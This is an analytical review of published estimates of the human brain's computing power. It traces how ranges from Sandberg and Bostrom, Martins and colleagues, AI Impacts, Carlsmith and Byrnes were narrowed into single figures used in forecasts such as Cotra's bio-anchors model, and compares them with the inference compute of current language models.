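This is the closest that AI Impacts comes to choosing a central range. It gave the most weight to its own conversion, but warned that the range did not include uncertainty about the method. That uncertainty matters because if each spike through a synapse needs 5 FLOPs instead of 530, the target is about a hundred times lower, and all of the narrower range falls below or within the 0.3 × 10^9 to 30 × 10^9 FLOPS per dollar that the page gives for the cheapest hardware in 2017.

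### The 2012 review's list of earlier estimates

*Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2012) collects many of the same estimates as the catalogue and adds a new one. The catalogue does not list this paper. Freitas's estimate of 10^14 bits per second also appears in the 2008 table. The three researchers wanted to know how much data a swarm of tiny robots would have to handle if it recorded the electrical activity of a living brain.

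Martins and colleagues adapted part of their list from the 2008 table. Their estimates run from 1.48 × 10^11 to 3.2 × 10^29 bits per second, a range of about eighteen orders of magnitude, compared with sixteen in AI Impacts' headline. Both ends are conversions of earlier figures and reflect no new evidence about the brain. The lower one is von Neumann's total for a lifetime of nerve impulses, divided by 60 years. The upper one is Tuszynski's 10^28 FLOPS multiplied by 32, the number of bits in a standard floating point number.

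Martins and colleagues applied this multiplication to some entries and left others in operations, so two rows may differ by a factor of 32 for that reason alone. They acknowledged that not all of the estimates were directly comparable. Their list improves on the 2008 table in places. It includes Merkle's synapse count of 10^16 and a figure of 3.6 × 10^15 from Sarpeshkar. For Seitz, it gives 2 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^18 synaptic updates per second, where the 2008 table has 2 × 10^12. This suggests that Sandberg and Bostrom, rather than Seitz, left out the synapses.

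### Counting spikes region by region

For their own estimate, Martins and colleagues divided neurons into three types by how they fire and gave each type an average firing rate. They used the mix of types in each brain region to calculate the region's average rate, then multiplied that by its number of synapses. Their estimate for the cortex depends heavily on one type.

| Type of neuron | Share of cortex | Spikes/s assumed | Contribution to average | Spikes/s recorded when awake |
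|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular spiking | 54% | 7.5 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Bursting | 43% | 30 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Fast spiking | 3% | 50 | 1.5 | 23.7 |
| **All** | **100%** | | **18.5** | **12.2** |

Multiplying 18.5 spikes a second by 1.64 × 10^14 synapses gives 3.0 × 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The cerebellum adds 0.6 × 10^15 and the other regions add about the same amount, for a total of 4.3 × 10^15.

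Bursting neurons account for 70 percent of the average firing rate in the cortex, and the values assumed for their firing rate and their share of neurons are both high. The assumed rate is for cells that receive suitable stimulation, and is twice what the paper reports from recordings during waking. The assumed share, 43 percent, is the top of a published range that starts at 4 percent. For the frontal lobe, where Martins and colleagues had separate data, the share is 5 percent and the average rate falls to 8.6. They had no such data for many other regions, including the cerebellum, so they assumed the same mix of neuron types there as in the cortex.

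Martins and colleagues report the total as accurate to within 20 percent. But the margins for the cortex and the cerebellum match the uncertainty in the synapse counts alone, so they treated the firing rates and the mix of types as exact.

The review's total measures the same thing as AI Impacts' TEPS figure but is 7 to 240 times higher. The synapse counts agree, at 2.4 × 10^14 against 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, so the whole difference comes from the firing rate. AI Impacts' rates are better supported, since the review's 18.5 spikes per second is about ten times a rate that Lennie's energy calculation rules out. Multiplying the review's regional synapse counts by AI Impacts' rates gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 4.8 × 10^14 spikes through synapses per second.

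### From spikes to bits

To get a data rate, Martins and colleagues assigned 2.8 to 5 bits to the timing of each spike, depending on the type of neuron. They multiplied this by 3.5 because the exact shape of a spike may also carry information. The average is about 13 bits per spike, and the total is 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second. (A note in the paper gives 5.7 × 10^16 for the cortex alone, but its inputs multiply to 3.9 × 10^16, the figure in the main table.)

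The values for timing are also fairly high. One of the measurements the paper cites is 0.01 to 0.2 bits for an average spike in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Using that range throughout would reduce the total to between 1.5 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 bits per second.

Martins and colleagues called their analysis an upper limit on the data the robots would need to process, because the thousands of synapses that share one neuron all receive the same spikes. They still preferred to record at synapses, arguing that synapses process signals and that a record of the neurons' spikes would miss this processing. Placing a robot at each neuron instead of each synapse would cut the data rate by a factor of about 2,500.

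They found their results "very roughly in accord" with the estimates of Merkle, Kurzweil, Dix and several others, and far below those of Thagard and Tuszynski, who counted molecules. The agreement is weak support for their results, since most of the people they agreed with also multiplied the number of synapses by firing rates of 10 or more spikes a second.

The paper does not give a figure in FLOP/s. A reader who wants one has to choose a conversion, and the conventions in use give very different answers:

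| Conversion | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Bits divided by 64, as Freitas did in 1996 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Bits divided by 32, the reverse of the paper's own rule | 2 × 10^15 |
| One FLOP per spike through synapse | 4 × 10^15 |
| AI Impacts' ratio for supercomputers | 2 × 10^18 |

Three of the four estimates fall inside the usual range of 10^14 to 10^16, but they all start from a firing rate that is probably at least ten times too high.

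## How forecasts and popular accounts turned ranges into single figures

Most people who used these compilations wanted one number to put into a forecast, an article or a video. Several also changed what the number meant, usually without noticing.

### Carlsmith's median in Cotra's forecast

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found it the most informative forecast on the subject. Cotra needed to estimate how much compute such a model would use when running, and she used the human brain as a guide.

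In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith gave a median estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s for one type of brain model and warned that the figure was not uniquely "equivalent" to the brain. Cotra used the same number as her "central estimate for brain FLOP/s". That wording omits both the type of model and the distinction between the compute that would be enough to match the brain and the compute the brain itself performs.

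She did not use 10^15 directly, however. It was the first step in a longer calculation:

| Quantity | Central value |
|---|---|
| The brain | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| A transformative model when running | 10^16 FLOPs per subjective second |
| Parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model | 3 × 10^14 |
| Training the model with 2020 methods | 10^31 to 10^38 FLOPs |

Cotra's figure of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is an estimate for an AI model, not the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra assumed the model would need ten times as much compute as the brain because AI designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's.

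To get the number of parameters, she assumed that each one takes part in 1 to 100 FLOPs every time the network runs, and that the network runs 0.1 to 10 times a second. That makes 0.1 to 1,000 FLOPs per parameter per second, so a model using 10^16 FLOPs per second would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She divided 10^16 by about 30 to get 3 × 10^14. She based the range of speeds partly on Carlsmith's estimate of how often a spike reaches each synapse, so this was the second time she used his report.

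The training requirement was then:

training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with P. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra thought anything from one subjective second to several years was plausible for H, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said that her forecasting model gave a range of about 22 orders of magnitude for training compute.

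Cotra weighted six such calculations. According to a summary of the forecast by the research group Epoch AI, three of them use the formula above with different horizons and together have 65 percent of the weight. A fourth, with 10 percent, replaces the parameter count with the number of bytes in the human genome. A fifth, with 5 percent, multiplies the brain's compute by the length of a childhood. These five, with 80 percent of the weight, all depend on the brain figure. The sixth, with 10 percent, counts the computation done by all animals with neurons over the course of evolution. The last 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are too low. The result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

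### How far the brain figure moves the dates

A different brain figure would have moved these dates less than its uncertainty might suggest. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy. At these rates, a tenfold increase in the compute requirement delays the dates by about two and a half years while spending is rising, and by about four years once spending reaches its limit.

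A tenfold increase in the brain figure can raise the training requirement more than tenfold, because a model with more parameters also needs more data. If data grows in proportion to parameters, the requirement rises a hundredfold and the forecast moves back five to eight years. The effect on the overall median would be somewhat smaller, since a fifth of the forecast's weight does not depend on the brain.

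The blogger Scott Alexander was less worried about such errors. In his 2022 essay on the forecast, he compared Moravec's old figure of 10^13 with Cotra's 10^15 and wrote that the difference "only delays things a few years". The delay would be closer to ten years, because a hundredfold fall in the price of compute takes that long if the price halves every eighteen months. It could be longer in Cotra's model, where a hundredfold increase in the brain figure can raise training compute ten-thousandfold.

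In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, but he attributes the error mainly to Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rather than to the brain figure. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 200 percent. Together with smaller underestimates, this meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander also reports that keeping only the calculation based on the human brain, with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates.

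Some recent forecasts still include an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model with a median of 2043, and in 2025 John Crox recalculated it with newer growth rates and got 2030. Other forecasters now start from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures. The AI Futures team, for example, needed no brain estimate to ask how long those tasks would have to be before AI could seriously speed up its own development. It guessed between a few weeks and a few months.

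Faster growth in effective compute also makes the brain figure less important in the models that still use it. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a hundredfold error in the training requirement moves the forecast date by only about two years.

### Changes in popular summaries

In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*, Alexander wrote that Carlsmith had concluded the brain "probably uses" 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, partly because this was "the number given by most experts". Carlsmith had asked how much compute would be enough to match the brain's abilities, and he wrote that there was no consensus on this in neuroscience or elsewhere. The essay makes the range seem much better supported than Carlsmith claimed.

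Alexander also explained the range by multiplying 10^15 synapses by one spike a second and one FLOP per spike. The product, 10^15, is the middle of Carlsmith's range on a log scale, but only because the errors cancel. The first two inputs are the highest values Carlsmith considered plausible, and the third is the lowest.

Published results of the calculation based on a human childhood differ by a factor of a thousand. Alexander multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, and got 10^24 FLOPs. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^27 as the result of "plugging in the numbers about brain FLOP/s". The extra factor is probably an allowance for human designs being less efficient than natural ones. An online textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, repeats Epoch AI's sentence almost word for word, but says the calculation covers a typical lifespan instead of the years up to adulthood.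 The longer period could account for a factor of two or three, not a thousand. Dividing 10^27 by the number of seconds in 32 years would give 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, instead of the 10^15 that Alexander used.

The 2008 roadmap's estimates have also been reduced to a single figure. In their script for a Rational Animations YouTube video on mind uploading, Liu and Writer wrote that Sandberg and Bostrom "found that other researchers' best estimates put this around 1 quadrillion", or 10^15, operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom reported no such central value. Ignoring differences in units, the median of the thirteen computing figures in their table is Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16, twenty times higher. The script's figure matches Carlsmith's median, and its notes cite his report for another calculation, so Liu and Writer may have misattributed his figure to Sandberg and Bostrom.

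The substitution matters more because the video is about emulating a brain, and the roadmap has its own, mostly much higher figures for emulation. Liu and Writer instead used the collected estimates of other researchers, most of which were not about emulation.

They kept some of the uncertainty, saying the true number could be much higher if important computation happens inside synapses, or much lower if software can replace groups of neurons. They also gave a high estimate, based on an artificial neural network that uses about 10 million operations per millisecond to imitate one cortical neuron. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to 10^21 operations per second. That is probably too high even for this method, since most of the cerebellum's many neurons are much simpler than the cortical neuron in the study.

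In a draft, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took a date from the wrong table. They wrote that, by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, computers could emulate a brain as a spiking neural network by 2019, or with metabolites and neurotransmitters included by 2029. A reader pointed out that 2029 was the date for enough memory. The date for enough processing power in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which AI Impacts also lists, was 2044. An emulation needs both, so the draft should have used 2044, giving a range of twenty-five years instead of ten.

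### The Metaculus question

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2019) posted *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* on the forecasting site Metaculus, asking the public to estimate how much computing power it would take to replicate human-level intelligence at about the speed of human thought. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The question applies if, by 2075, there is a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer system that matches human intelligence. It resolves when somebody publishes an estimate accurate to within a factor of five.

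These conditions combine the two quantities most often confused in brain compute estimates. A forecaster who expects the first success to be an emulation might reasonably answer 10^19 or more, while one who expects an efficient AI program might answer 10^14. The median answer therefore depends partly on which technology forecasters expect first.

In a snapshot from about September 2024, the question's page, titled *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?*, showed these results from 122 forecasters:

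| Point in the combined forecast | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 7.3 percent of the probability is below | 10^12 |
| Lower quartile | 6.8 × 10^14 |
| Median | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| Upper quartile | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| 4.9 percent of the probability is above | 10^26 |

The middle half of the forecast spans nearly five orders of magnitude. The median is more than ten times the top of the usual range of 10^14 to 10^16, and that range holds at most 43 percent of the probability. The crowd therefore gives little support to the figure that most popular accounts quote, although many of the forecasters may have no special knowledge of the subject.

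Aguirre defended high figures with an argument from physics. He said he would be surprised if evolution had not brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit, which would put the brain at around 10^20 bit erasures per second. But neurons spend much of their energy sending signals from one place to another, which does not require erasing anything.

### Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14

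The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made that objection and argued for a much lower figure than the crowd's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asked how much compute it would take to run an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after people learn how to build one. He called 10^14 FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". This bound applies to AI software that people have had time to improve, not to the first such system or to the emulation of a brain.

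Byrnes started from Carlsmith's multiplication and lowered most of the inputs:

| Step | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Reduction for software that does not imitate neurons | None | About 100-fold |
| Result, in FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^11 to 10^12 |

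Byrnes did not state the figure in the last row, but it follows from his inputs. Quoting 10^14 as his best estimate therefore overstates it by a factor of a hundred or more.

His first change is well supported. He found that the figure of 10^15 synapses came from an unexplained number in a talk and from a calculation that rounded up several times and treated every neuron as a large cortical one. AI Impacts' synapse count also supports the lower end. He preferred a firing rate of 0.1 per second partly because the fastest-firing neurons are small and have fewer synapses. Lennie's energy calculation gives a similar rate for the cortex.

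The case for one FLOP per spike is weaker, because Byrnes relied partly on a model in which the branches of a cortical neuron do little more than combine inputs with ANDs and ORs. He suspected that real neurons also do other things.

He gave no justification for the hundredfold reduction beyond the general point that simulating a calculator's transistors is a wasteful way to multiply two numbers. In December 2025 he added an example from games consoles. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, and emulating it perfectly required a PC running at about 3 gigahertz. Emulators good enough to play the games ran at 25 megahertz, about a hundredth of that speed. The example shows that a hundredfold reduction is possible, but engineers knew exactly what the console was supposed to do, which nobody knows about the brain.

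Byrnes put the chance that one 2023 gaming PC would be enough at 75 percent. He based this partly on the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. It also depended on his estimate that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which the card could read a hundred times a second.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He said the correction made little difference to his conclusions, but it removes most of the margin. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and even if it did, the card could read that much only ten times a second. Byrnes argues that a person uses only a small part of their memory at any moment.

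Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, had objected before publication that compressing the brain's memory would greatly increase the compute needed to use it. Byrnes replied by comparing the cortex to the language model GPT-3. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOPs, while the tenth of the cortex that does similar work would use 3 × 10^12 in the 0.3 seconds it takes to have a thought. This would make GPT-3 ten times as efficient. But a forward and backward pass usually takes about six FLOPs per parameter, or about 10^12 for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also assumes that one pass accomplishes about as much as one human thought.

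Other critics argued for around 10^17 FLOP/s, for two reasons. The first is that graphics cards reach their rated speed only on dense grids of numbers, whereas most possible connections between neurons do not exist. A card that also processes the missing connections might have to handle 10^15 connections a hundred times a second. This objection applies more to the gaming PC than to the count of operations, since a different chip could skip the missing connections.

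The other reason is learning. If the chemistry that changes each synapse has about ten important variables, and a program has to update them a hundred times a second, 10^14 synapses need 10^17 operations per second. Byrnes agrees that a capable AI must keep learning while it runs, but he thinks that the vast majority of spikes have nothing to do with learning and that software could therefore skip most of these updates.

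## How questions, methods and source selection narrowed the range

The main compilations contain estimates from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, but most later writers quote figures between 10^14 and 10^16 FLOP/s. The table compares the compilations and two sets of emulation figures that readers often use in the same way. Figures are in operations per second unless marked otherwise.

| Compilation | Question | Sources | Span | Central value | How the compiler chose it |
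|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle (1989) | Raw power of the brain | Own synapse, retina and energy estimates | 10^12 to 10^16 | None | Concluded 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Bostrom (1998) | Human-level intelligence | Moravec's retina estimate, own synapse count | 10^14 to 10^17 | None | Kept both as a range |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Functional equivalence | Three functional estimates | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^16 | Added a safety margin |
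| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), levels | Emulation | Own figures for eight levels | 10^15 to 10^43 | None | Reported a poll that favoured 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), table | Mixed | Thirteen earlier computing figures | 10^12 to 10^28 | None | Listed without weighting |
| Martins and colleagues (2012) | Data carried by spikes | Earlier estimates, own regional count | 10^11 to 3 × 10^29 bits/s | 5.5 × 10^16 bits/s | Used own count |
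| AI Impacts | Mixed | 2008 figures, Drexler, own TEPS conversion | 10^12 to 10^28 | None | Listed without weighting |
| Carlsmith (2020) | Task performance | Four methods, more than 30 experts | 10^13 to 10^17 most plausible | 10^15 | Judged what one type of brain model needs |
| Zanichelli and colleagues (2025) | Emulation | Two models of their own | About 10^19 | 10^19 | Counted operations and scaled up |

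Five of the nine rows have no central value. Only Kurzweil and Carlsmith asked how much compute would match the brain's abilities and then settled on a single figure, and neither got it by averaging a list of estimates.

The question, the method and the choice of sources all narrowed the range, but their effects overlap. Dropping the emulation figures lowers the top of the combined range from 10^43 to 10^28, and also dropping Thagard's protein count and Tuszynski's microtubule count lowers it to about 10^18. Dropping only those two counts leaves the top at 10^43. The number of orders of magnitude attributed to each cause therefore depends on which figures are dropped first.

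### Emulation or task performance

Whether an estimate was for emulating the brain or matching its task performance made the largest difference. Level 5 emulation, the middle of the range favoured in the 2008 roadmap's workshop poll, needs 10^22 FLOP/s as printed. That is ten million times Carlsmith's median for task performance. Kurzweil estimated both in the same book, and his figure for emulation is a thousand times higher. In these comparisons, task-performance estimates are three to seven orders of magnitude lower than emulation estimates.

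Some of that gap comes from the roadmap's fixed update intervals. A spiking network that updates only when spikes occur needs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, only twenty times Carlsmith's median. If that level of detail is enough to preserve a particular person, the two questions have fairly similar answers. The gap reaches seven orders of magnitude only if an emulation has to include ion channels.

Carlsmith also distinguishes several questions about task performance: the least compute that could do the brain's tasks by any means, the compute needed to do them in a brain-like way, and the compute needed by software that people could realistically find. His median of 10^15 is for a particular type of brain-like model. The minimum by any means could be much lower, and the first software that people find could need much more.

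Later papers can easily change the question when they borrow an estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) looks for the compute sufficient for "human-level mindedness" and adopts Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, which it correctly describes as an estimate for brain-like competence achieved in a brain-like way. But Carlsmith defined task performance only by inputs and outputs, and noted that a system that matches them may or may not be conscious. His figure is a reasonable unit for counting minds only if having a mind depends on computation at roughly the level of detail he considered, and his evidence does not address whether it does.

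### How much the method decides

Counting spikes through synapses and assigning one operation to each restricts the estimate to between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, assuming 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and average rates of 0.1 to 100 spikes a second. Accepting the evidence for average rates of 0.1 to 1 narrows the range to between 10^13 and 10^15.

Carlsmith lists nine authors who used this method, including the engineer Carver Mead, who got 10^16 in 1990, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who got 10^15 in 2017. The median of the nine results is about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's own median. Carlsmith got a lower figure because he used lower firing rates, even though he allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike.

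Estimates of brain compute depend heavily on the assumed firing rate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, well above the usual range. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per neuron for each firing and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second, the fastest a neuron could fire given its brief recovery time after each spike. At 0.1 to 1 firings a second, with the other inputs unchanged, the result is 8.6 × 10^12 to 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The maximum rate suits a machine that must handle every neuron firing at once, but the brain's energy supply could not sustain such activity.

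The method constrains the answer much less once an estimator models what happens inside neurons. Carlsmith compares several ways to calculate whether a neuron fires, each scaled up to 10^11 neurons:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|
| The simple unit common in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 10^17 |
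| Artificial network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 10^21 |
| The detailed neuron model itself | Perhaps 10^24 |

All five estimates are mechanistic, yet they span eleven orders of magnitude. So counting parts of the brain leads to a figure near 10^15 only if the estimator also assumes that simple models of those parts are good enough.

Some evidence supports this assumption. In tests that Gerstner and Naud reported in 2009, a simple neuron model with a moving threshold predicted about 60 percent of the spikes of one cell type and 82 percent of another's. But the experimenters drove the cells by injecting current, which bypasses any computation in the dendrites when it is injected into the cell body. No one knows, either, how accurate a model's predictions must be for it to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith has the impression that a substantial fraction of computational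 neuroscientists with a view on the matter, perhaps a majority, would consider even the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary. However, he did not survey the field, and his sample of experts may have leaned towards low estimates.

### Recalculating the 2008 table

None of the compilers published an average of the 2008 table, so the following calculation is new. It summarises the table with and without its two molecular estimates to test how much the choice of sources matters.

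The calculation uses twelve of the thirteen computing figures and counts every operation, instruction or bit as one FLOP. It leaves out Fiala's row because that row measures a flow of data. Including it at one FLOP per bit would raise the first mean by 0.1 of an order of magnitude and the first median by 0.15. Where a row has only a range, the calculation uses the midpoint on a log scale, which is 10^13 for Merkle's retina estimate and 10^16.5 for Malickas. For Merkle's energy row, it uses the main figure of 2 × 10^15.

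The corrected versions change two rows. Seitz's estimate rises from 2 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^16, the product of its inputs, and the Hodgkin–Huxley estimate rises from 1.2 × 10^18 to 1.2 × 10^21.

| Rows | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, as printed | 10^17.0 | 10^16.2 |
| Ten, without proteins and microtubules, as printed | 10^15.2 | 10^15.7 |
| All twelve, corrected | 10^17.6 | 10^16.4 |
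| Ten, without proteins and microtubules, corrected | 10^16.0 | 10^16.2 |
| Nine, also without Hodgkin–Huxley, corrected | 10^15.4 | 10^16.0 |

The selection of estimates affects the geometric mean much more than the median. In the table as printed, dropping the two molecular rows lowers the geometric mean about fiftyfold and the median about threefold. After the corrections, dropping them lowers the geometric mean about fortyfold and the median less than twofold.

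When the molecular rows are excluded from the printed table, correcting the two errors raises the mean of the remaining ten rows almost sixfold, to the top of the usual range. Without the corrections, those rows seem to support a figure close to 10^15. There is a good case for also dropping the Hodgkin–Huxley row, since it describes a detailed emulation. Dropping it lowers the corrected mean to 10^15.4 but leaves the median at 10^16.

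The medians are all between 10^15.7 and 10^16.4, so no reasonable choice among these rows gives a median near 10^14. The lower end of the usual range comes from individual estimates such as Moravec's, and from low firing rates that most authors in the table did not use.

Thagard's multiplication should have given 10^26. Correcting it would raise the mean of the twelve rows by another quarter of an order of magnitude. Using Carlsmith's mistaken 10^21 for both molecular estimates would instead lower the mean from 10^17.6 to 10^16.8. Neither change would affect the median.

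### Why agreement is weak evidence

Carlsmith calls the usefulness of the synapse-count estimates "strongly correlated", which matters because a median cannot remove an error that most of the entries share.

Suppose nine authors estimate the same quantity. They all borrow one doubtful input, which is typically wrong by one order of magnitude, and each also makes a separate error of about the same size. For the average of their exponents, the typical error follows from this formula:

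(typical error)^2 = (shared error)^2 + (separate error)^2 / number of authors

The scatter between the authors reflects only their separate errors, not the error they share. If a reader assumes there is no shared error, the formula gives the average a typical error of a third of an order of magnitude, or a factor of about two. With the shared error included, the typical error is slightly more than one order of magnitude, or a factor of eleven. The average of the nine estimates is therefore less accurate than the average of two independent ones would be. Adding ninety-one more authors who borrow the same input would make the average look accurate to within about 25 percent, but its typical error would still be a factor of ten. A median behaves in much the same way.

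The 2008 table has a shared input of this kind. In the corrected list without proteins and microtubules, six of the ten rows multiply the number of synapses by at least 10 events a second. If all six instead used one spike a second and one operation per spike, with their synapse counts unchanged, the median of the ten would fall from 10^16.2 to 10^14.0 and the geometric mean from 10^16.0 to 10^14.8. Changing a single disputed input can therefore move the median across the whole usual range.

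Estimates also become dependent when authors take figures from one another. Cotra's forecast and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* both take 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith, as does *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The figure's appearance in all four works therefore reflects only Carlsmith's judgement. *GATE* converts it to about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs a year, then raises this to 10^24 a year, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. It allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way.

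### How independent the other methods are

People have also estimated the brain's compute from the retina, from energy and from communication, and these estimates overlap the usual range. Their agreement would be good evidence for that range if the methods were independent and reasonably precise, but the methods vary a lot in both independence and precision.

Researchers can estimate the brain's compute from the retina without using firing rates or synapse counts, but the result depends on which program they use to model the retina. Moravec's program gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith also considered two artificial neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells. The one Maheswaranathan and colleagues published in 2019 implies 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the brain, and the one Batty and colleagues published in 2017 implies 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

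Even those figures depend on a guess about how many retinal cells can share one network. Carlsmith assumed 2,500 cells for the first network, which comes to about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. A typical experiment covered only 5 to 15 cells, which would make the compute per cell about 200 times higher. Together, the retina estimates cover at least eight orders of magnitude, so they would overlap a range of 10^14 to 10^16 even if the true figure were far outside it.

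**The visual cortex** gives another functional estimate. Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOPs per image, and ran it at ten images a second. For his middle case he multiplied this by 100 to cover human abilities that the program lacks. He then assumed that image classification uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's:

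10^9 × 10 × 100 / (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

This estimate is close to the usual range and uses no firing rate or synapse count. But Carlsmith calls the two adjustments "very made-up". The same adjustments would give 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 if applied to a leading program for locating several objects in an image, which needs 300 times as much compute. He treats the result only as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low.

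Merkle's energy-based estimate of 2 × 10^15 is only partly independent of Carlsmith's. It does not use a synapse count or an assumed firing rate, but Carlsmith's low firing rates also come mainly from the brain's energy budget, so the two estimates partly rest on the same fact. Both also treat the arrival of a signal at a synapse as the basic unit of computation.

The energy ceilings are more general but too high to narrow the range much. The ceiling from Landauer's principle is nearly a million times the top of the usual range. A tighter ceiling is based on ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the brain's energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten to do something as useful as one FLOP. That would limit the requirement to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, still 2,000 times the top of the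 usual range.

**Communication** gives the least independent check, at least in the version from AI Impacts, which starts from the same count of spikes through synapses.

Christiano suggested comparing the brain with Nvidia's V100 chip instead. By his rough estimates, the chip moves data at least ten times faster than the brain over short distances and 300 times faster over long ones. If the brain compares no better with the chip in arithmetic than in communication, matching it should take no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. But storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 such chips, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which resource one matches. Matching communication puts it at the lower edge of the usual range, and matching memory puts it above the range.

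The functional estimates are the most likely to provide independent support, because they start from programs that do something useful. They give some reason to doubt that vision requires a brain-wide figure far above 10^17, but they are too imprecise to favour 10^15 over 10^13 or 10^17.

### What current AI models need

The amount of compute used to run AI models offers a more direct check on whether 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. Models can now write software from a description and solve hard competition mathematics problems, both of which Carlsmith gave in 2020 as examples of tasks a brain can perform. If they do this with much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^15 FLOP/s is more than enough for those tasks.

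A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) gives the standard approximation for the compute this takes:

FLOPs = 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of two comes from each parameter being used in one multiplication and one addition. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, so only their active parameters count.

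DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as most people read:

2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

A budget of 10^15 FLOP/s is 270 times what DeepSeek-V3 uses at this speed. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024 and newer models are stronger, but even a model with thirty times as many active parameters would use about 10^14 FLOP/s at the same speed.

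Hard problems often take long reasoning or many attempts, which raises the total computation. One of Carlsmith's example tasks was to answer a set of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within six hours. In that time, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s could process about 290 million tokens with DeepSeek-V3, enough for a great deal of trial and error. The formula omits the computation needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, which can become significant in very long texts.

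Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes. Writing 50 tokens a second for a single user requires reading 1.85 terabytes of parameters every second, nearly twice what one V100 can read, although the arithmetic would use less than 4 percent of the chip's capacity. A computer with enough FLOP/s may therefore still be unable to run the model at this speed.

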